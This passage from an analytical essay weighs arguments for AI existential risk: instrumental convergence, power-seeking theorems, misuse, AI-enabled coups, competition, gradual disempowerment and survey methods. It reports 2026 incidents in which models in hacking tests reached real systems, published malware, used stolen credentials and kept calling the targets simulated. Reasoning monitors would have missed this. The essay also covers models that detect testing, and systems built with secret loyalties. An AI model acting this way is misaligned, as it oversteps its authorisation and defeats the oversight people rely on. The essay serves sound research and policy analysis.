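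David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, thinks the argument depends on a claim that its supporters have not established. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separated three versions of Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. The weakest is that power would help agents with many different goals. A stronger one is that many agents will therefore pursue power. The strongest, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, is that they will pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Showing that AI systems will be imperfectly aligned does not establish the strongest version, since a system that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned but need not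 seek that much power.

He is right that the step from the weakest version to the strongest needs its own argument. But he asks for more than Carlsmith's premises require. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is about a wide range of intelligent agents, whereas Carlsmith needs only some deployed systems to seek power, and counts their combined effects. A thousand systems that each take a little more control than they should could together do what none of them set out to do. The comparison with bank robbery therefore looks less reassuring, since banks need guards even though most people don't rob them. However, a few bad systems would face opposition from people and from better-behaved AI.

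Thorstad's earlier paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) describes a "wise fool" problem. Many arguments assume an AI wise enough to defeat humanity but too foolish to grasp why it shouldn't. Carlsmith's report contains a reply. If engineers train a program to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't cause it to start trying to win, even once it has learned what people mean by "good" and "right". Thorstad distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and says that anyone who expects an AI to lack the motivation must argue for it. That is a reasonable demand, and the dispute therefore depends mainly on whether an AI that understands morality would be motivated to act on it.

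Some researchers have tried to supply the missing argument with mathematics. The best known result is in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a toy example, an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room and settle in any of three places. If four different values are assigned to these outcomes in every possible way, shutting down is best in only a quarter of the assignments, so the agent does better to stay on in most of them. Turner and his colleagues proved more generally that, under their definition of power, states that leave more options open give an agent more power for most ways of assigning rewards.

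Thorstad objected that avoiding shutdown is far less than conquering humanity, and that counting options doesn't predict what any particular agent will do. He imagined replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, an enormous network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents would choose Dreamland, so adding it would be an easy fix for the danger. If a clever agent would instead treat all of Dreamland as one dull option, then the number of options doesn't reliably predict its behaviour.

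Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to agents that accept any plan that is good enough, which answers the objection that real systems don't optimise perfectly. It does not answer Thorstad's main objection that engineers don't choose an AI's values at random, a point Garfinkel also made with his example of aeroplane windows. The theorems make it less surprising that a planning system might resist shutdown, but they add little to the case that real ones will seize control.

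Thorstad also told GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons, which shows that it understood the problem. This does not show whether a model that talks this way will also act this way, but the evidence from 2026 bears directly on that question.

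### Could they succeed?

Grace thought people exaggerate how much power intelligence brings. A Stone Age genius may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean, thanks to knowledge and institutions that millions of others built up. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists of the century. So we should not expect a machine somewhat cleverer than a person to invent better weapons than an entire society can.

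The best reply to Grace's argument is that there would be more than one machine. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine millions of AI systems, each only about as capable as a person, running large parts of the economy and the military. Copies of one system might also coordinate better than human groups do. Grace herself guessed that AI would be better than people at coordinating and at drawing on recorded knowledge. Her argument works well against the scenario in which a single, extremely intelligent machine takes over within days, but less well if people have already handed much of the work to a large population of AI systems. In that situation, people could lose control gradually even if no AI were seeking power.

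She also asked whether a takeover would be worth the effort. Controlling the universe would probably help her romantic life, she wrote, but it would take so much effort that the idea is laughable. The same may be true for an AI that wants to increase Amazon's market share. A takeover would presumably become easier as AI systems came to run more of the world, but nobody knows how much easier.

Grace also objected that the argument seems to prove too much. Corporations pursue goals that don't match human welfare, they seek power and they are far more capable than any individual, yet they haven't ended human control of the world. Carlsmith answered that corporations are made of people, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them. Grace had anticipated this answer and said that, if it is right, the argument about AI should state these differences as premises. It should, but adding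 them doesn't make the argument much less plausible. Overall, she concluded that AI risk is "a reasonable concern", but she didn't see how anyone could come to think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

Critics in the press have mostly relied on simpler arguments, and Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed three of them. They found little support for the complaint that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because politicians have kept addressing those harms. California's governor, for instance, signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. They conceded that some distraction is possible.

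A second argument is that AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious, so society should work on those failings instead of worrying about AI takeover. Swoboda and colleagues replied that if every accident counts as human failing, the claim is trivially true and gives no guidance. To learn which failings matter most, people would have to study the takeover scenarios anyway.

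The third argument is that people will have many chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one", and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt once asked whether people wouldn't notice the danger and turn the machines off. Swoboda and colleagues answered that a superintelligence could copy itself, break into networks and talk people into helping. They thought stopping before anyone builds such a system was more promising, but doubted that companies would cooperate, since no leading laboratory joined the six-month pause that an open letter proposed in 2023.

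Their reply about switching machines off is weaker than it looks because it assumes a superintelligence. It barely applies to the less capable systems that would come first, many of which people may be able to catch and correct. Refuting three popular arguments also doesn't show that the risk is high. Grace and Thorstad raise more serious objections, which still hold.

### What the incidents of 2026 add

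On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases of its Claude models gaining access to the systems of real organisations. Anthropic found a fourth case in August and published a fuller study in September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

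In each case the testers had set the model a hacking exercise and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected to the internet. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, and each run involved 10 to 34 hours of work. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository and used login details from one of the affected machines to enter a real company's database. It kept writing that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't.

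Anthropic found that the models interpreted evidence in ways that allowed them to continue, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the target was real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but attacked about as often. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked much less once the researchers added hints that nobody had authorised the attack.

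Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

GPT-4o's refusal looks less reassuring because a model can give the right moral answer when asked and then do the opposite while working on a task. Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had described price-fixing as unethical but found reasons to take part in it during a business test. The hacking incidents also show power-seeking on a small scale. The models gained access, accounts and credentials that nobody had intended them to have, because these were useful for something else, as the weaker versions of instrumental convergence predict.

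They are not examples of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. In its four cases, all from hacking tests, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence, and some of the models tried to stop the task. When Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from many kinds of testing and training, it found no further cases as serious. That is reassuring, but the company was assessing its own product and relied on Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. It has since agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, investigate.

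The failure to detect these problems is more worrying. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misalignment this serious. A monitoring system that reads models' written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated. Carlsmith's argument requires that flawed systems look good enough to deploy, and he had expected ordinary testing to catch many problems unless the systems were actively deceptive. Here testing missed a serious problem without any sign of a plan to fool the testers.

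There is also evidence that training helps. In a simulated replay, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Biased reasoning of this kind has generally declined across Anthropic's released models since the Claude 4 series. But the newer models took harmful actions in the replay only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about how far the results apply to the real world. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) listed a related ability, an AI system knowing whether it is in training or in use, as a separate precondition of the danger. If a model can tell that it is being tested, its behaviour is a poorer guide to what it will do in use.

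These incidents are early warnings of the kind Garfinkel expected gradual progress to bring. Whether they lead to much correction may depend on what people blame for them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne predicted that people would be tempted to blame AI accidents on human error or an easily fixed feature. In July Anthropic described its first three incidents as closer to operational failures, but by September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was also at fault.

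### Which premises hold up

Carlsmith's conclusion follows from his premises, so the argument is as strong as they are. Two of the premises now look close to settled, namely that APS systems are feasible and that companies have strong incentives to build them. The models in the hacking tests planned for many hours and treated access as a means to an end, and companies are competing to sell agents that work on their own. If both premises are certain and Carlsmith's other four figures stay the same, the product of all six is 9.9%. It should perhaps be higher, because he chose 40% for the difficulty of alignment partly because he thought fifty years was a long time to make progress, and much of that time is gone if the systems arrive in the 2020s.

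Alignment is plausibly much harder than building something that merely looks safe, but this is unproven. Evidence from 2026 strengthened half of this premise by showing that developers can miss serious flaws before release. The improvement in newer models counts somewhat against the other half, that a safe system is much harder to build. The possibility of deceptive systems is a good reply to Grace's point about learned values, but it doesn't establish how often training produces such systems.

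There is now some support for the premise that deployed systems will seek power and do enormous damage, because models do gain unauthorised access when it helps with a task. But a few intrusions during tests without safeguards fall far short of a trillion dollars of damage. Thorstad asked for evidence about how far AI systems would go, and that evidence is still missing. Grace's doubts about long-term goals have been only partly answered.

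Permanent disempowerment is the weakest premise. It requires engineering failures to continue while governments, companies and other AI systems all fail to contain them, and testing a single model reveals little about whether that would happen. Supporters can describe how it might happen but can't yet show that it is likely, even given a disaster on the scale Carlsmith describes. His 40% estimate is little more than an informed guess.

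The final premise, that permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, depends more on values and definitions than on evidence. It is true by definition if the term "existential catastrophe" covers any permanent loss of human control, as the wide definition does. Carlsmith instead defined the term by how much value the future would lose, so the premise could be false if AI systems made good use of a world they had taken without permission. He put the chance of this at about 5%.

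## Arguments that do not need an AI with goals of its own

Carlsmith's argument fails if engineers learn to build AI systems that reliably do what they are told. Four other arguments would still hold. People could use obedient systems to kill millions, or to take over a state. Competition could drive companies and governments to run risks that none of them wants. And institutions that no longer need people could stop serving them.

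All four arguments appear in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a 2024 snapshot of its list, as "catastrophic tools", "human non-alignment", "multi-agent dynamics" and "loss of control via inferiority". Two more of the ten, "competent non-aligned agents" and "second species", describe a takeover by misaligned AI. The remaining four are about the speed of change, systems that nobody understands, the size of AI's impact and expert opinion. They give reasons to expect trouble without describing a separate catastrophe.

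Each of the four arguments has to show that the harm it describes would be an existential catastrophe and not just a terrible one. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count an irreversible collapse of civilisation as existential, along with extinction and permanent disempowerment. A disaster that killed a billion people would be none of these if the survivors could rebuild.

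AI could also cause an existential catastrophe gradually. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a risk decisive if it would come as an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. She calls a risk accumulative if smaller disruptions would gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. The classic case is mostly about decisive risk, and she thinks this has led people to treat surveillance, manipulation and job losses as separate from existential risk.

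### Misuse for mass harm

Some technologies could threaten humanity if anyone developed them, and engineered pathogens are the usual example. AI could speed up their development and make them available to many more people. Mass death would follow if AI gave attackers an ability they lacked, someone with that ability wanted to use it, and defences failed. All three assumptions can be disputed, but none is about the AI's own goals. Sienicki and Sienicki note that people can do severe harm by misusing systems that have little autonomy.

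The danger of people misusing AI doesn't rule out AI takeover, since both dangers could exist at once. But some people find the misuse argument so much more believable that they use it to dismiss takeover. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of how people reason about AI risk, records eight speakers who argued that AI is a tool directed by people, so the danger to civilisation comes from misuse and not from autonomous AI.

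Kasirzadeh cites a 2022 experiment as evidence that AI lowers the technical barriers. In it, the company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals investigated whether AI could help create toxic compounds similar to the nerve agent VX. Someone would still have to make and deliver such a compound, so the experiment supports only part of the first assumption.

One objection is that all this applies to technology in general. In *Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, a point-by-point reply to the AI Impacts list, an AI researcher wrote that if humanity can't handle a new weapon invented with AI, it probably couldn't handle the same weapon invented by people. But the speed of invention matters because defences take time to build. *Infinite Potential*, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), reports on exercises at RAND, an American research organisation, based on a scenario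 in which AI gives people dangerous help with viruses. The proposed defences included better biological surveillance and early warning. A government would be much better prepared if it had thirty years to set these up rather than three.

It is harder to show that misuse could end humanity. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, published in Scientific American, Michael Vermeer describes how he and two colleagues at RAND tried to work out how an AI that wanted to cause extinction could do so. They concluded that firing all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could come close to killing everyone it reached, but the attacker would still have to reach communities that had cut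 themselves off. Extremely potent greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but only if someone produced a few hundred million tonnes of them without being stopped.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it aimed to, controlled the necessary physical systems, persuaded people to help while it hid its actions, and could keep operating after society collapsed. Human attackers can supply the aim, but they would struggle to keep operating because they would need food, power and medicine from the society they were destroying. A machine that could maintain itself would not have that problem, so misuse is a less plausible route to extinction than misaligned AI.

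Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI that had taken control could spend billions of years driving humans to extinction. That is a fair point about such an AI, but it doesn't support the misuse argument, since a terrorist group that releases a virus does not control anything afterwards.

Defenders of the misuse argument can still argue that 800,000 scattered survivors might never rebuild civilization. Nobody knows whether they would, but they would have tens of thousands of years to try, and they would start with more knowledge than the people who built the first cities. The misuse argument is a good reason to worry about millions or even billions of deaths, but a much weaker reason to worry about an existential catastrophe.

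### AI-enabled human takeover

Rulers have always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers who can refuse to fire and officials who can refuse to carry out orders. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar argues that AI could remove this check. Amazon takes 1.5 million people to run, but a small group with a large AI workforce might run something comparable without persuading anyone that its aims were acceptable.

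Hadshar describes several ways to stage a coup with military AI. A government might build systems that obey a particular official instead of the law. Developers might give systems a secret loyalty to a few people, which later generations of AI might inherit. A country far ahead in hacking might take control of many systems at once.

She also imagines a slower route, in which a fictional company called Apex automates AI research in 2029, gains three of the nine seats on a council that runs American AI development, and supplies the council's AI advisers. By 2035 Apex's systems draft most of the proposals and evaluate the options. When people ask their own AI assistants about Apex's growing power, the assistants persuasively reassure them. A coup would be a decisive event in Kasirzadeh's sense, whereas Apex accumulates power until its executives could seize control openly but don't need to.

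The argument doesn't need misaligned AI, and progress on alignment could even make it stronger, since a perfectly obedient machine would never refuse an illegal order. It does need four other things:

- AI can replace most of the soldiers and officials a ruler depends on.
- One group gains control of enough of those systems.
- Opponents at home and abroad fail to stop it.
- Its rule becomes permanent.

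Some evidence suggests that control over AI is concentrated. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through the providers' programming interfaces. One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expected highly centralised power to spread from the digital world into every other sector, particularly physical assets. But the three companies compete with one another and none of them has an army, so their market share is only weak evidence about the risk of a coup.

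The strongest objection is that seizing one institution is very different from controlling the future. Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, powerful people fight hard to keep their power, and no government today rules the world. Hadshar accepts that a successful power grab could still be a long way from that kind of control. She answers that the first group to automate AI research might pull so far ahead that others couldn't catch up, and might then outgrow the rest of the world economically.

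No country now earns more than a quarter of the world's income. If a country with exactly a quarter grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would take almost 25 years to reach 99%. If it doubled its income every year, it would take less than nine. In both cases it would have to keep its lead throughout, while every other government could see what was happening. Hadshar lists many complications that make this outcome less likely, and considers it possible only with a concerted effort.

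Permanence is also hard to achieve. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.1%, the chance of lasting that long would rise to 37%. AI might do this, because surveillance could catch plots early and machines wouldn't defect when a leader died. Nobody has tested whether it would, and a regime that depended entirely on AI would have new weaknesses, including the possibility that its AI was misaligned.

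A permanent world dictatorship would count as existential under the wide definition, but how bad it would be depends on the rulers. AI Impacts' version of the argument is that people who broadly agree about what is good today might, with far more power, choose futures that others would consider catastrophic. It also gives the objection that human values might be fairly similar after enough reflection. This objection is not very convincing when applied to the sort of person who stages a coup.

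### Competition past safe limits

According to the competition argument, even a company that worries about AI might refuse to slow down because it would lose customers to its rivals. Suppose ten companies each decide whether to skip a safety check, and each one that skips it adds an independent 2% chance of a disaster that would hurt everybody. If all ten skip it, the chance of disaster is 18.3%. A company that keeps the check while its rivals skip it loses customers and lowers the chance only to 16.6%. All ten might prefer that everyone keep the check, but each has a reason to skip it.

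Governments face the same problem with weapons. Hadshar expects militaries to want safeguards on autonomous systems, but thinks conflict between great powers might push them to deploy the systems too early.

This argument assumes that rivals gain from taking risks that partly harm others, and that they can't make an agreement that holds. It doesn't require anyone to be malicious or any AI to be misaligned. Economists have long known that the first condition is common. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a literature review, reports that safety research receives much less money than work on making AI more capable. That fits the first condition but doesn't establish that it applies to AI, because carmakers presumably also spend more on making cars than on making them safe.

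There are two good objections. The first is that every powerful technology intensifies some competitions. *Ten counter-arguments* says one could make the same case against electricity. The second, from AI Impacts, is that AI's effect on the world's many competitive situations is unclear, and AI may well ease some of them.

The other objection is that only a few companies and countries lead in AI. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that so few parties, dealing with one another repeatedly, should be able to cooperate, and that trustworthy AI could help them. Repeated dealings do let rivals punish cheating, but only if they can detect it. A government can count a rival's missile silos by satellite more easily than it can tell what the rival is training in a data centre.

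Competition leads to catastrophe only by making some other danger worse, such as war, misuse or misaligned AI, so the harm can be no more severe than that danger. RAND's analysis suggests that humanity would survive a nuclear war, for example. The argument is most useful for explaining why safeguards against the other dangers might fail. Carlsmith relied on it when he predicted that companies would deploy flawed systems for fear of being left behind.

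Competition can also change who makes decisions, even if nobody acts recklessly. A reader of *Ten counter-arguments* described a company whose board insists that the chief executive use an AI adviser. When she overrules it and is wrong, shareholders trust the adviser a little more. Companies that keep overruling good advice lose money, and over the years more decisions pass to machines.

### Institutions that stop needing people

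*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) describes how people might lose influence over their institutions as AI replaces human labour and decision-making. Governments have moral reasons to look after their citizens, but they also have practical ones, because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines do the work and AI companies pay most of the tax, the practical reasons disappear. AI systems would also produce most of what people read and watch, and officials would leave more decisions to AI. Each change would make the others harder to resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, summarises the result as an effectively irreversible drift in which institutions slowly stop serving human interests.

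This could happen without a jump in capability, a coup or an AI that seeks power. But the argument makes five contested assumptions:

- AI takes over nearly all the work for which institutions need people.
- Institutions then stop serving the people they don't need.
- Owners and political leaders lose control too.
- Resistance fails everywhere.
- Nobody can reverse the loss.

In Kasirzadeh's own example of accumulative risk, society breaks down instead. By 2040 automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and fake content has destroyed public trust. Then a cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies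 that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere.

COVID-19 shows that a crisis can become global very quickly, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it isn't evidence that the damage would be permanent. Kasirzadeh gives a believable account of how separate harms could combine into a global disaster, but the step from there to an irreversible collapse has little support.

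Gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on that step, because the economy could do very well while people lost their influence over it. It is difficult to show that they couldn't get that influence back. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI isn't enough to show this, since people may still be able to overrule the systems, replace them or change the rules.

Davidson objects that some people would keep power. If machines did all the paid work, he argues, the income would go to the people who owned them. Governments could tax anything the AI systems earned for themselves, and people with money would still decide which films, news and advice were worth paying for. This would leave a small, extremely powerful group of owners, executives and officials, and he couldn't see how they would lose control too if honest AI advisers were warning them. He guessed that everyone losing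 power despite well-aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

Defenders of the argument reply that people can have formal power without real power. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the King's name, but he has almost no say in how it is spent. They also argue that ownership is only as secure as the state that protects it. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but they couldn't if nobody needed human workers. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* supports them on one point, that control isn't always zero-sum and several parties can lose it at once.

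The example of the King supports both sides. English kings did lose their power, but they noticed it happening. Charles I fought Parliament to keep his and was beheaded, and the threat of revolution helped persuade later monarchs to give up theirs. This suggests that today's leaders would also notice and fight back, as Davidson expects. His argument is the stronger one on whether everyone would lose power. But he agrees that nearly everyone could lose power through markets and cultural change even if nobody set out to seize it, and if that became permanent, it would be about as bad for most people as a successful coup.

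Davidson tried to write the strongest version of the argument himself and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his version, hundreds of companies compete to sell AI that is slightly misaligned. Customers come to prefer systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, and adopt beliefs that justify handing AI more control. This scenario requires AI to stay slightly misaligned for a long time, which Davidson doubts would happen because millions of AI systems would be working on the problem.

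Jedlička objects that these scenarios leave out resistance. He thinks Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes the feedback that makes matters worse but not the feedback that would slow the decline. Workers have resisted new technology before. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different laws, which would make a uniform worldwide loss of control less likely.

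The historical examples are weaker than they look. Jedlička himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Strikes work because employers need the strikers, and the argument concerns a world in which employers wouldn't need them. His point about differences between countries is better, because the loss would not be global if even one large country kept people in charge. Defenders of the argument would have to argue that such a country would fall so far behind that it had to give way, so their case also depends on the competition argument.

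### Overlapping arguments

AI Impacts' warning against adding up the risks applies here because these arguments describe some of the same events and share some premises.

A coup carried out with AI may also be a takeover by misaligned AI, so adding the probabilities of the two can count the same event twice. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that people who used AI to seize a country would have to trust it with the job and could not easily use other people to control it, which would make it very easy for misaligned systems to take power. Suppose Mara puts the chance of a catastrophe that starts with a human coup at 6% and the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 5%. If both figures include a 3% chance of a coup in which the AI keeps the power, the chance of either catastrophe is 8%, not 11%.

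Arguments can also share a premise. Suppose five arguments each describe a different catastrophe, and all of them require AI to replace most human workers. Someone gives that premise a 20% chance of being true and thinks that, if it is true, each catastrophe independently has a 50% chance of happening. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then 0.2 × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 19%. Each catastrophe has a 10% chance overall, so adding the five chances would wrongly give 50%, and treating them as independent would wrongly give 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. More arguments with the same premise can't raise the total above 20%, because none of the catastrophes can happen if the premise is false.

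The same evidence would then move all five estimates together. If it became clear that AI was not going to replace most workers, all five would fall to zero. Five arguments with separate premises would be much more robust, even if each was no more likely to be right on its own.

### How the five arguments compare

The table covers misaligned takeover as well as the four arguments. It lists three of Carlsmith's six premises as contested, the ones about alignment being much harder than building something that looks safe, about enormous damage, and about permanent disempowerment.

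| Argument | Contested premises | Present evidence | Severity reached | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse for mass harm | Three for mass death, four for an existential catastrophe | An experiment on designing toxic compounds | Millions or billions of deaths; extinction is unlikely | Some people would survive and could rebuild |
| Human takeover | Four | A few companies dominate the market | Existential if worldwide and permanent | Seizing one state is far from controlling the world |
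| Competition | Two, plus those of the danger it worsens | Companies are racing, and safety gets much less money than capabilities | No more than the danger it worsens | Every powerful technology intensifies some competition |
| Gradual disempowerment | Five | Some workers displaced, some decisions delegated | Existential if worldwide and permanent | Owners and leaders would keep their power |
| Misaligned takeover | Three | Models gained unauthorised access during tests | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Nobody has shown that AI would go that far |

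The argument from misuse requires the fewest contested premises to show that AI could cause a very large catastrophe, while the argument from misaligned takeover requires the fewest to show that it could cause an existential one. These counts are rough, because anyone can split a premise in two or merge it with another. The argument from competition has the best present evidence, since people can watch companies race to release new systems. Misaligned takeover would be the most severe outcome, because a machine that could maintain itself would not need to keep any humans alive.

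The argument about human takeover has the best answer to its strongest objection, which is that seizing one state does not give a group control of the rest of the world. A large lead in automated AI research is at least a specific way the group could gain that control, though a speculative one. The argument would also still apply if AI were made completely obedient, which would defeat the argument about misaligned AI.

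These results don't combine into a single ranking, because the tests measure different things and people can reasonably weigh them differently. Someone who thinks a pandemic caused by misuse is ten times as likely as a takeover by misaligned AI could still rank misuse lower if they thought extinction would be a thousand times worse than a hundred million deaths. Someone who cared mainly about people alive today might rank misuse higher. A ranking would also present the arguments as alternatives, when some of them depend on each other. Competition would rank last on severity because that argument doesn't describe a separate catastrophe, but an agreement that reduced competition would probably make the catastrophes in all the other arguments less likely.

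## Surveys of the wider AI field, and how sampling and wording shape them

Most AI researchers don't work on safety, and they may judge the arguments for AI risk quite differently from people like Mara. Two teams have surveyed thousands of them and published results that seem to conflict. Half of the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey put the chance of human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, at 5% or more. When a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers what worried them most about AI, only about 3% named existential risk.

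### Two surveys, two questions

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The team wrote to about 20,000 authors, everyone they could reach from five conferences and one journal. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey conducted the following summer of a broader group, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. That team took names from a popular online repository of research papers.

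| | AI Impacts | UCL |
|---|---|---|
| Date | October 2023 | June–July 2024 |
| People invited | About 20,000 | 99,516 |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 4,260, of which 3,718 answered the open question |
| Payment | $50 | None |
| Question | The probability that AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" |
| Main result | Median of 5% | 3% named existential risk |

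The 5% and 3% figures are compatible because the first is a probability and the second is a share of people. If 1,000 researchers all put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5%, 30 of them might worry about it more than any other AI issue, while the other 970 worry more about fake videos, lost jobs or biased hiring software. AI Impacts would then report a median of 5%, and UCL would report that 3% were most worried about existential risk.

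Any of those 970 could defend both answers. A researcher may worry less about a 5% chance of extinction at some unknown date than about a fake video her parents believed last week. She may also never have thought about extinction before estimating its probability for a survey.

Nobody seems to have asked the same AI researchers both questions, but pollsters have done something similar with the American public. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival, yet Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

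O'Donovan and colleagues concluded that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" and worry mainly about how people use it. Their survey supports the second claim better than the first. Of the respondents, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most intellectual work, was inevitable, and only 24% disagreed. Although 87% thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, someone who expected a 95% chance of a much richer world and a 5% chance of extinction might give the same answer.

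The AI Impacts result is just as easy to overinterpret, because a researcher who answers "5%" may not worry about extinction either before or after taking the survey.

### What UCL counted as existential risk

The UCL team sorted the 3,718 written answers by hand. One researcher drew up 65 categories from a tenth of the answers. The team then settled on 51 categories and assigned each answer up to three. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes spending a summer as the main coder and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories.

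The existential risk category contained 3.4% of answers, or about 126 people. One of them wrote "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction". The UCL team counted alignment and control (4.0%), power concentration (3.9%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. The sample answer for disempowerment was about the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI becomes more capable, which AI Impacts would count as existential if it were severe and permanent.

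Five of UCL's categories could include fears of losing control to AI: existential risk, alignment and control, disempowerment, advanced AI (2.0%) and unspecified safety fears (1.6%). They add up to 12.0%, but one answer could fall into several categories, so the share of people could be as low as 4.0%. Some of those people had smaller problems in mind. The sample answer for alignment and control was about making important decisions with AI that might not share our interests, which needn't end in catastrophe.

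Other threat models are harder to find in the results. A researcher who feared an AI-enabled coup would probably be counted under power concentration, along with people who dislike the dominance of a few technology companies. One who feared engineered pandemics would probably be counted under malicious use, the largest category at 10.6%, along with people worried about ordinary crime. The 3% therefore mostly measures worry about the most familiar scenario, in which AI itself destroys or takes over humanity.

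Still, UCL's main finding holds even if all five categories are counted in full, because 88% of researchers would have named something else. About 5% of those who thought AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't. People who doubted that AGI was coming were more likely to worry about hype.

### Who answers a survey

O'Donovan and colleagues give the response rate for their UCL survey as 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started it. Only 5,318 finished (5.3% of those invited), and the team analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%). AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace answers critics of her own survey, puts UCL's rate at 4% and hers at 15%. But her 15% includes everyone who answered any question, so it is more comparable to UCL's 7.6%. The fairest comparison is between completion rates, which were 14% for AI Impacts and 5.3% for UCL.

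A low response rate distorts a survey's results only if people with one opinion are more likely to reply than people with another, which is called a selection effect. If the people who reply have the same opinions as the people who don't, even a 5% response rate gives accurate results.

Suppose 10% of a field is worried about AI risk. Worried researchers reply to a survey at a rate of 15%, because they care about the subject, and everyone else replies at 7%. Out of 1,000 people invited, 100 are worried and 15 of them reply. Of the other 900, 63 reply. The survey team receives 78 responses, 15 of them from worried people, and reports that 19% of the field is worried. The general formula is

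share among respondents = (w × a) ÷ (w × a + (1 − w) × b)

where w is the true share of worried people, a is their response rate and b is everyone else's. The number of people invited doesn't appear in the formula, so sending ten times as many invitations would give the same 19%. The extra answers would only make a wrong result look more reliable.

Uneven response rates could noticeably skew the AI Impacts results. If researchers who put the risk at 5% or more had been twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up half of the respondents but only a third of the field.

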